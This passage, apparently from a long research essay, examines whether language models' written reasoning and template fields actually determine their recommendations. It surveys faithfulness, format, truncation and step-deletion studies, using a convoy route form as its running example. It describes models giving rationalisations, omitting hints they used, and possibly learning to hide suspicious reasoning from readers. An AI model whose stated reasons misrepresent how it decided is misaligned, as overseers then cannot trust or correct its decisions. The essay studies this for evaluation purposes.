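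Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to find out. Hao and colleagues asked why Einstein was missing from the list. When the inserted reason was extreme (hatred of humans), the three models reported it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. More often they gave an unrelated explanation, such as covering a range of fields. They reported milder reasons more often, and one model, Qwen3-235B, did so 70.9% of the time.

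A broader check would compare all the visible reasons with the hidden ones instead of only looking for a planted hint. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) has a language model judge whether an explanation is consistent with the hidden steps. The judge's instructions describe a model that guesses in its hidden reasoning and then presents a careful derivation. Such a judge could catch a form that hides a guess. But the hidden reasoning may itself be a rationalisation, as in the "Baby Shark" case, so the visible and hidden reasons may agree even when neither is related to how the model chose.

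### What training rewards

Developers usually train a reasoning model in stages. After the model has learned to predict text, they may use supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and a program rewards its outputs, commonly based on whether the final answer is correct and the format is as required.

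A model that recommends the right route on a valid form receives the same reward whether it compares the three risk scores or picks the route directly and writes plausible scores. Training favours using the reasoning only on problems hard enough that the model would otherwise get them wrong, because working through those problems earns more reward.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, compared versions of the same models after different kinds of training. They wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, in areas from code to law. They placed the argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Their measure of faithfulness combines three conditions:

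RF(o, o′) = 1 if χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1; otherwise 0.

Here o is the model's normal output and o′ its output after the insertion. The condition χ requires the reasoning, any explanation and the answer to take the same position, or give an explicit reason for a change. The condition κ requires the insertion to have changed the position of the reasoning or the answer. The researchers counted only problems where the flawed argument opposed the model's original position. Across 12 models, about half the cases failed.

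They then looked at two model families whose developers had released versions from different stages of training:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B, faithful cases | Olmo-3-7B, faithful cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Both | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by about 14 points in one family and 10 in the other. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo-7B's score, so the drop may come from combining the two, or from something particular to those releases. Two families of small models are not enough to tell. The comparisons also use different shares of the problems. For example, 54% were usable for the MiMo-7B version with reinforcement learning alone, and 72% for the version with both.

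Across the 12 models, most failures came from outputs that became incoherent after the insertion, and fewer from insertions that had no effect, so the fall does not show a rise in idle reasoning. A model that starts from the flawed argument, silently corrects it and gives the right answer fails the test. Han, Lee and Do argue that current rewards don't encourage coherence, and they tested this on a publicly available reward for reasoning steps. On average, it scored incoherent outputs slightly higher than coherent ones, 0.67 against 0.63. But incoherent outputs scored higher for only two of the four models, so the safest conclusion is that this reward depends little on coherence.

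Training could also explain why visible answers leave things out. Young suggests that rewards based on the answer may teach models to mention a hint in the hidden reasoning, where it is useful, but not in the visible text, where it might look suspicious. Young did not train any models to test this.

### Does the form make models reason worse?

The template format itself might also make models reason worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, which stores information as named fields and values. A researcher named Kurt repeated the tests, found that structured output improved the answers, and attributed the original result to prompts that differed in more than the format.

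Later experiments separated the possible causes. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, with and without four formats. For the six open-weight models, the format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of 144 comparisons on the reasoning tasks and raised it in 4. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for constrained decoding. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average from the request alone. The open-weight models recovered most of their loss when they could reason freely before formatting the answer.

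In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that how much a required format lowers a model's accuracy depends on how much capacity the model has to spare. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without a detailed JSON form. With the form, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. To test whether the long instructions caused the drop, Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7%, so most of its drop occurred only with the JSON.

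Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku 4.5 in mathematics. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that Fan used a long form and harder problems. Fan attributes much of Haiku's loss to the model running out of tokens before it finished. Running out of tokens can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o-mini, which still lost 28 points when its token budget was large enough to finish.

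The design of the form can matter more than the use of JSON. In a separate run, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text, 51% with a light requirement to produce valid JSON, and 34% with Fan's detailed form. It scored 10% when the settings forced it to submit its answer through a tool call, because it wrote the call without writing out any reasoning first.

The results of Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, often support the other side of this dispute. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in three formats and assessed each of the 24 combinations at two thresholds of statistical significance. They found no causal effect of format in 43 of the resulting 48 scenarios. At the stricter threshold, format had an effect in two combinations. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML, a similar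 format, raised accuracy on a letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%.

On a task about running computer systems, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%. Chance could explain the difference, but the result does not rule out an effect. GPT-4o scored above 88% on half the tasks in free text, so it may have had capacity to spare on those. On Fan's harder mathematics problems, it lost 12 points. A large loss therefore seems most likely when a model near its limits has to fill in a long form, and unlikely when a strong model fills in a short one.

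A required reasoning field can also improve a model's answers. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, models sorted items into categories with made-up names, using definitions written into the schema. Requiring them to fill in a reasoning field before the label raised scores by 15 to 24 points wherever a model had room to improve. Enforcing a schema without such a field seems to do much less. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts with and without a schema for models that take customers' orders, and the share of orders with the right content changed by less than five points in all four models.

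### Accuracy and use are different questions

These accuracy figures don't show whether a model used what it wrote in the fields, because none of the experiments changes an entry to see whether the answer changes too. The experiments compare a form with free text, or a form that has a reasoning field with one that doesn't.

A reasoning field can improve accuracy even when its content goes unused, as in the example of hazards pasted in from another day's form. This may be because the field gives the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it has to choose. In the sorting task, the field may also have led the models to go over the definitions again just before they picked a label.

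Accuracy can also stay the same even when the recommendation depends entirely on the field. Suppose a model picks the safest road in 80 cases out of 100 without a field for risk scores. With the field, it always follows the scores it writes there, which correct ten of its earlier mistakes and introduce ten new ones. It is still right 80 times out of 100, but a planner who corrects a score can now change the recommendation.

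Many individual answers can change even when average accuracy changes little. In Lee and colleagues' tests, about 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, but average accuracy fell by only a few points. Many other answers must therefore have gone from wrong to right, though ordinary randomness may explain some of the changes in both directions.

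Han, Lee and Do found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and their measure of faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. Chance could easily explain this result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, checks separately whether the answer is right and whether the written steps validly lead to it, because text can help a model reach the right answer without being a sound record of how it got there. Sonnet's 89% with and without Fan's form therefore doesn't show whether it relied on every field or none.

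## Can a reader spot unused reasons, and do they matter if the answer is right?

Designers of decision-support systems often rely on a human reader to catch bad reasoning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for military planning software, calls for clear justifications of each predicted outcome so that a commander can judge whether a plan is the best one. A reader can tell whether the reasons are convincing and, with access to the evidence, whether they are correct, but can seldom tell whether the recommendation depended on them.

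### AI judges and bad steps

An organisation with thousands of forms to review may use a second language model to judge them. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well such judges find a flaw when the researchers know where it is. They took 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had marked every step correct. In each solution, they had a language model rewrite one step from the middle so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. One rewrite subtracted 19x where the original had added it.

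In the first test, the judge saw the solution up to the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to name the bad step. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: caught the flaw | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: named the right step | Whole solution: false alarms |
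|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges did fairly well when someone pointed them to the suspect step. When they had to check a whole solution, even the best judge reported an error in four out of ten flawless solutions, so its reports were weak evidence of a real error. The flaws that o4-mini caught were in steps with more mathematical symbols than the flaws it missed. Hazard entries are mostly prose and might be harder to check, though nobody has tried this test on them.

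Judges were also not very sensitive to missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. Each judge's average score was less than one point lower at 70% deletion than at 10%. All three judges were models from 2025 using a single fixed prompt, so newer models or better instructions may improve the results.

But even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that a reader can spot unused reasons. Mittal and Arike's first two tests cover what they call "causality", meaning that each step follows logically from the ones before. They did not check whether any answer depended on any step. Nothing after the altered step could have depended on it, because the later steps already existed when the researchers inserted it. The judges could catch the altered step only because it did not fit the text around it,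 and a reasoning field that the system does not use can fit the surrounding text.

### Why the text doesn't settle it

When the scores and the recommendation on the route form agree, even a careful expert who has only the text can't tell whether the model compared the scores or repeated the last convoy's route. But if they contradict each other, as when the form scores route B at 4, the highest of the three, and recommends it anyway, the reader knows that the model didn't follow the scores as the instructions required.

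People do badly when researchers ask them directly which parts of a text mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used chains of thought that two models had written for grade-school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, left everything else in place, and had the model rewrite the next sentence. If the new version had a different meaning, the original had depended on the deleted sentence. They then showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which it depended on, and asked them to identify that one.

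Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Neither a technical background nor extra time on a question made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally trace this to the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the length was still in the question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what came next.

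That example also shows a weakness of the test. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began planning its first step instead of stating the length, but it may well have reached the same total anyway. Levy and colleagues measured what affects the next sentence, while a reviewer of a form wants to know what affects the recommendation, and people might find that easier to judge. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a careful reader can see which reasons the model used.

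### Do written reasons make people trust wrong answers?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether AI answers to hard problems from an engineering entrance exam were correct. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

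| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but no more wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points. Each figure in the last column comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could explain both that rise and the fall when people saw both sides.

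In 83.0% of cases, people reported that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, so the argument could not have influenced the answer.

An earlier experiment suggests that reading forms one at a time, as people usually do, makes false reasons harder to notice. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had 99 people rate headlines that a model proposed along with its reasons. The researchers had told the model to give false explanations for some of them. People trusted these responses as much as the others when they rated each one separately, but ranked them lower when they compared several side by side. The study measured only self-reported trust, and writing a headline carries little risk.

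Other features of a response may help readers judge an answer more than its reasons. According to Palod and colleagues' review, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

Few of these experiments involve soldiers or analysts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was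 right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the chance of following the advice when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Military training may explain the difference, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI. The advice also came without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether a page of hazards and scores would make officers easier to mislead. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested.

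Professional crime analysts often check an AI system's suggestions against their own non-AI methods, according to *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026). This check can catch a bad suggestion regardless of what produced it, but it doesn't test whether the AI's stated reasons influenced the suggestion.

### Are idle reasons harmless when the answer is right?

A planner might not care whether the hazards field influenced the model's recommendation of route A, as long as route A is the safest road and the convoy arrives. Many experienced officers also make good decisions that they explain badly.

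Unused reasons can mislead a reviewer about later answers even when the current answer is right. Suppose a model has recommended route A for 30 days because the request mentions that convoys normally take it, and A really was the safest road each time. A reviewer who has read 30 sensible sets of hazards and scores will probably believe that the model weighs the hazards. Thirty good recommendations do justify some confidence, but only for similar days. If bombs appear on route A on day 31, a model that relies on accurate scores will switch roads, but this one will still recommend A, perhaps even after giving it a low score. The extra confidence the reviewer gained from reading the reasons was never justified.

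A commander's correction can also have no effect, so a recommendation that suited the original information on the form may stay the same even when the correction makes it wrong. For example, a commander might learn that the bridge on route A is damaged and raise A's score to 5, but the model still recommends A when it answers again. Somov and colleagues' results with edited queries suggest that models sometimes ignore corrections like this.

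With three scores and a simple rule, the commander would notice if the model had not used the scores. Unused assumptions are more dangerous. If the model never used the assumption "the weather stays dry", it will still recommend A after the commander deletes it. The unchanged recommendation is no evidence that A is a good choice in the rain, but the commander would naturally take it as such and may send trucks down a road that floods.

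The third harm is a record that gives the wrong reason for the decision. After a month of safe arrivals on route A, the staff may credit the scoring method and introduce it in another region, where the model has no customary route to repeat. If the convoy is attacked instead, investigators may spend weeks improving the attack reports behind A's score of 2 while the remark about the usual route stays in every request. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. Its chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers look for the wrong fault.

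The planner is right, though, that a mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or how they found it. Unused reasons likewise do little damage if an officer checks the route form by comparing each hazard with the road reports, checking the scores and applying the rule. If A comes out lowest, the officer has good grounds for choosing it even if the model only copied the last convoy. The officer can also redo the comparison by hand after a correction, and can record these checks as the reasons for approving the plan.

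Unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever else is true, a risk assessment can fail because of something it leaves out. If a bomb on route A is in the road reports but not on the form, every entry on the form can be true and A can still be the wrong road. To find the omission, the officer has to read the reports, which is much of the work the system was supposed to save. An AI judge that saw only the form could not find it either.

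### What reasoning text is good for

Researchers disagree about how much a reader can learn from chains of thought in general. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can't explain a model's answer without further tests, and that many researchers forget this. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument relied on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did this.

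However, they distinguish three ways the text can fail and explain what a reader may still conclude in each case.

In the first case, something in the prompt pushes the model towards an answer and the model invents a derivation for it. Barez and colleagues call this text actively misleading, because it describes a process that did not produce the answer. To detect it, one has to change the prompt and run the model again. An example would be a route form that discusses only bridges and landslides when the colonel's preference decided the route.

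The second failure is silent correction. For example, a model working out a triangle's perimeter gives the longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. The text is partly useful because the answer is right, even though the written steps don't lead to it. This is the only one of the three failures that a reader can detect from the text alone.

The third is a hidden shortcut. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used something like a memorised table of approximate sums alongside a calculation, but it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Only examining the model's internal workings can reveal this. Barez and colleagues consider such text incomplete rather than false, and useful once other tests support it. That seems generous for the addition example, because the model described a method it apparently hadn't used.

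The evaluation organisation METR is more optimistic. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, this time with a clue to the answer. A model that now got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out, such as a brainteaser hidden in an email exchange.

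In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. It did nearly as well on easy clues, which models often used without mentioning them.

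A reader can sometimes infer what produced an answer. o3 could do so because an honest attempt at a very hard problem tends to look different from an answer taken from a clue. But METR could trust o3's verdicts only because it had already established by experiment which runs used the clue, and nobody has that information for a stack of completed route forms.

Part of the dispute is about what should count as faithful. Under METR's relaxed standard, a chain of thought is faithful if it shows every major step, even if the model claims to have seen the clue in a dream. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models METR tested were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to the first version of Barez and colleagues' paper, also rejects the stricter standard, arguing that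 leaving out a hint doesn't make a text unfaithful, because no step-by-step account could include everything a model computes. In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that tests based on hints can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need its chain of thought on hard tasks, and they want researchers to assess faithfulness task by task. METR's argument should account for their caution that a model may need the extra tokens without needing their content. Some models solve more problems when they can write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots.

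METR's optimism applies poorly to the route form, since a capable model can pick the lowest of three scores, or the obviously safest road, without writing anything down. It applies better to a plan for 40 units with a dozen conflicting constraints, because the model probably has to work out intermediate results in writing. But if the model does that work in hidden reasoning, METR's findings are a reason to read the hidden reasoning, and the model may still not use the fields that the commander sees.

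## What happens to the answer when the reasoning is cut short?

The simplest way to test whether a recommendation depends on the reasoning fields is to delete some of their contents. In a truncation test, the tester cuts the reasoning short, makes the model answer immediately, and checks whether the answer matches the original. If the model still recommends route A when the hazards and scores are missing, it did not need them to choose A. It is harder to establish whether the model used them when they were present.

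*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test for free-form chains of thought. The test needs little adaptation for a template.

### Running the test on the route form

A tester could take 200 past convoy requests, each with three possible roads, have the model complete the whole form for each one, and record its recommendations. The tester then keeps only the first quarter of the text in each form's reasoning fields. To prevent the model from rewriting the missing text, the tester supplies the form up to the start of the decision field and lets the model add only the letter of a route. The tester repeats this with none, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning.

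Agreement is the share of requests on which the new answer matches the original one. Here are invented results for two systems:

| Reasoning kept | Agreement, system 1 | Agreement, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 35% |
| 25% | 85% | 45% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 75% | 96% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotted against the amount of reasoning kept, system 1's agreement is a high, nearly flat line, while system 2's climbs steeply. The area over the curve, meaning the area between the curve and the 100% line, reduces each plot to one number. With five evenly spaced points joined by straight lines, it is

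area over the curve = 1 − 0.25 × (a₀/2 + a₂₅ + a₅₀ + a₇₅ + a₁₀₀/2),

where a₂₅ is the agreement with 25% of the reasoning kept, and so on. For system 1 this gives 1 − 0.25 × (0.41 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.96 + 0.50) = 0.095. For system 2 it gives 0.356. A larger area means that the answers changed more when the reasoning was missing.

If the three routes are equally likely, two unrelated answers will match 33% of the time by chance. System 2's 35% is therefore about what guessing would produce, while system 1 had usually arrived at its recommendation before it wrote anything. Chance matches also limit the area. Even a system that guessed until it had all its reasoning would score only about 0.58, so 0.356 is higher than it looks.

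Chance agreement rises when one road is usually the best. If A is the right road on 160 of the 200 requests, a model that writes "A" whenever its reasoning is missing will match its full answers 80% of the time, assuming those are all correct. It would look much like system 1 even if it carefully compared the scores whenever it had them. In a fairer set of requests, A, B and C would each be the best road about equally often.

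The last row also needs checking, because random token choice can change the recommendation even on a complete form. If repeated runs on complete forms give the same recommendation only 90% of the time, then 90% agreement on half-empty forms is no evidence that the missing half mattered.

### The first results

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collected 100 chains of thought for each question, and cut each chain short after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

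| Questions | Area over the curve | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | +15.3 |
| Logic exam | 0.26 | +1.0 |
| General knowledge | 0.12 | +3.8 |
| Text completion | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | +4.4 |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | +2.7 |
| School science, harder | 0.05 | +2.3 |
| School science, easier | 0.02 | +0.8 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra and less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. The area was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The logic exam had the second largest area, yet accuracy rose by only one point, so the reasoning must have made almost as many correct answers wrong as it fixed.

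Larger models tended to depend on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Answers to sums also changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a capable model can often predict the answer confidently without writing out any reasoning.

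A control experiment tested whether extra computation alone could explain why reasoning helps. It replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of reasoning for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any question set and fell slightly on some, which suggested that extra computation alone was not enough to explain the benefit.

Some newer models do answer more accurately when given filler text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots or counting sequences between a question and the answer and allowed no written reasoning. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2 also improved, but Qwen 3 480B did not improve on addition.

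The models were calculating while they processed the dots. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, from the activations at those positions with 82% to 94% accuracy. They then copied the stored results of DeepSeek V3's computation at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the second system's answer about 35% of the time, but it produced the first system's exact answer only 6% of the time.

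Replacing the reasoning with filler therefore no longer ensures that the model answers without reasoning. If a tester replaces the hazards with dots and the model still recommends A, it may have assessed the hazards again while processing the dots. An uninformative entry such as "standard hazards apply" could also give the model room to calculate. Running the form with blank fields as well as with dots helps separate the effect of extra computation from that of the entries' content. If the model chooses worse roads with blank fields but recovers with dots, the field probably helps by providing computation. If only the real entries restore its performance, their content probably matters.

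### How early does the answer settle?

Current models often write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning, which leaves much more to cut. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of this reasoning. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with numeric answers, writing a search query and choosing a software tool. For multiple choice, they closed the reasoning early and supplied the start of a JSON answer field, so the next token had to be a letter. A truncation test on a template would work in much the same way.

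The answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back. Datta and colleagues therefore also counted changes in a smoothed version of the data, which accepted a new answer only if it lasted for several sentences. The table shows how often the smoothed answer stayed the same as the one the model gave with no reasoning.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
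|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Numeric answer | 23.5% | 37.5% | 14.6% |
| Search query | 63.0% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Choice of tool | 98.8% | 100% | 96.1% |

Across all four tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer had settled. The reasoning rarely made a difference when the model chose one tool from a list, the task most like choosing one road from three. This fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that a probe can often predict a tool call before the reasoning begins.

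The reasoning mattered far more in mathematics. Stopping Qwen3-4B almost immediately lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on multiple choice and about 60 points on the numeric problems. The model needed much of its reasoning on these problems, but it could often have stopped before the end. A probe trained to detect when the answer had settled could save about 500 tokens per question while lowering accuracy by less than two points.

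"Explain later" is still a stronger description than the data support, because some of the later text may be checking. A model might settle on route A early and then reread the reports for attacks on that road. If it finds none, its answer stays the same. The test identifies the decision in hindsight, as the last change of answer, so it counts this check as text written after the decision, even though the model might have switched to route C if it had found an attack.

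### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, made smaller cuts. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, kept the question and all the other sentences, and asked for the answer again. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also showed the model each sentence on its own, to see whether it gave the original answer, and shuffled the sentences three times. A chain of n sentences takes 2n + 3 runs. The procedure costs about $1 to $2 per model and task, and it works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

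They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, usually with several hundred examples each. These are some of the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for solving grade-school mathematics problems:

| Model | Step necessity, reviews | Step necessity, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
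| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% |

On 486 medical exam questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer only 1.7% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty sort reasoning into three modes, using step necessity and the accuracy a model gains by writing its reasoning out. They call the reasoning genuine when the gain is more than 20 points and necessity is above 20%. When the gain is that large but necessity is 20% or less, they call it scaffolding, because the writing helps but no single sentence seems to matter much. When both are low, they call it decorative. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning about film reviews was decorative, since it lowered accuracy by about a point. Kimi-K2.5's reasoning about mathematics was scaffolding, with a gain of 94 points and a necessity of 1.4%.

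Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to justify each step barely changed necessity, which was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary prompt. With 100 cases, chance could easily explain that difference. A template that tells the model to "justify each score" may therefore produce longer entries without making the recommendation depend on them. A different rewording raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

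Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. But Han, Lee and Do found that adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuned models lowered a different measure of faithfulness.

The o4-mini figures also look wrong. Basu and Chakraborty calculate the score by multiplying necessity by one minus sufficiency, where sufficiency is the share of sentences that recover the answer on their own. On film reviews, o4-mini scored 0.87 with a necessity of 88%, so its sufficiency can't have been more than about 2%. But there are only two possible answers, so guessing would recover the original answer about half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini often returned no usable answer and the scoring program counted this as a change.

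Basu and Chakraborty had already found one fault of this kind. The program that read Claude Opus's answers on news topics at first picked up topic names mentioned in passing. When they corrected it, the measured necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

### When several reasons support the same answer

The low figures have a different weakness, because a hazard can have a necessity of zero even if the model took account of it. Imagine that the form lists three hazards on route B (two recent bombs, a collapsed culvert and a hostile checkpoint) and that the model rejects B if it sees even one of them. Deleting any one hazard doesn't change the answer, because the other two remain. Each hazard therefore has a necessity of zero, although deleting all three would make B look acceptable.

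Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy on the scale needed is implausible. They argue that if a model has k independent lines of reasoning, each enough to reach the answer, removing one sentence can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 separate lines of reasoning.

The inequality allows up to 1,000 lines but does not require that many. Two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because the second line still supports the answer whenever the tester breaks the first. A short review may easily contain two words that each show the writer disliked the film.

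Deleting a sentence also leaves the model's later text in place, and that text may preserve the deleted sentence's effect. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. Claude Opus wrote first that nine eggs remained and then that 9 × $2 = $18. After the researchers deleted the first step, the model still answered $18, as expected, since the second step states the result. The model may well have relied on the nine from the first step when it wrote the second.

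The route form has the same structure. Deleting the hazards but leaving the scores should not change the recommendation, because the hazards have already affected the scores. To find out whether the hazards mattered, the tester must also delete the scores or have the model rewrite them. Truncation avoids this problem because it removes everything after the cut.

Leftover results probably explain much of Kimi-K2.5's scaffolding. The model gains 94 points by writing out its work. Unless its direct answers failed for some technical reason, extra computation alone is unlikely to account for so large a gain, since filler added at most 30 points in Brauer and colleagues' tests. It is more plausible that Kimi used its intermediate results and that the remaining sentences usually still contained or implied the answer.

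Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a measure that deals with some of this redundancy. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and record how far the model's probability of giving its original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered as well. The True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|E₁| + |E₀|),

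where E₁ is the effect of the step when the earlier steps are intact and E₀ its effect when they are altered.

The hostile checkpoint is the last of the three hazards. If the tester alters its entry but leaves the bombs and the culvert unchanged, the probability of recommending A might fall only from 0.95 to 0.94. If the tester has already altered the other two hazards, altering the checkpoint might lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.40. The checkpoint's score would then be the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. This score indicates that the model can use the checkpoint as a reason, even though the form did not strictly need it.

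On competition mathematics, Zhao and colleagues still found scores of 0.005 or less for nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps all at once, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. Removing many steps together is a stronger test than removing one, although the surviving half could repeat some of what the deleted half contained. Much of the written reasoning therefore does seem dispensable, but necessity figures near zero exaggerate how much.

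### Needing the reasons and using them

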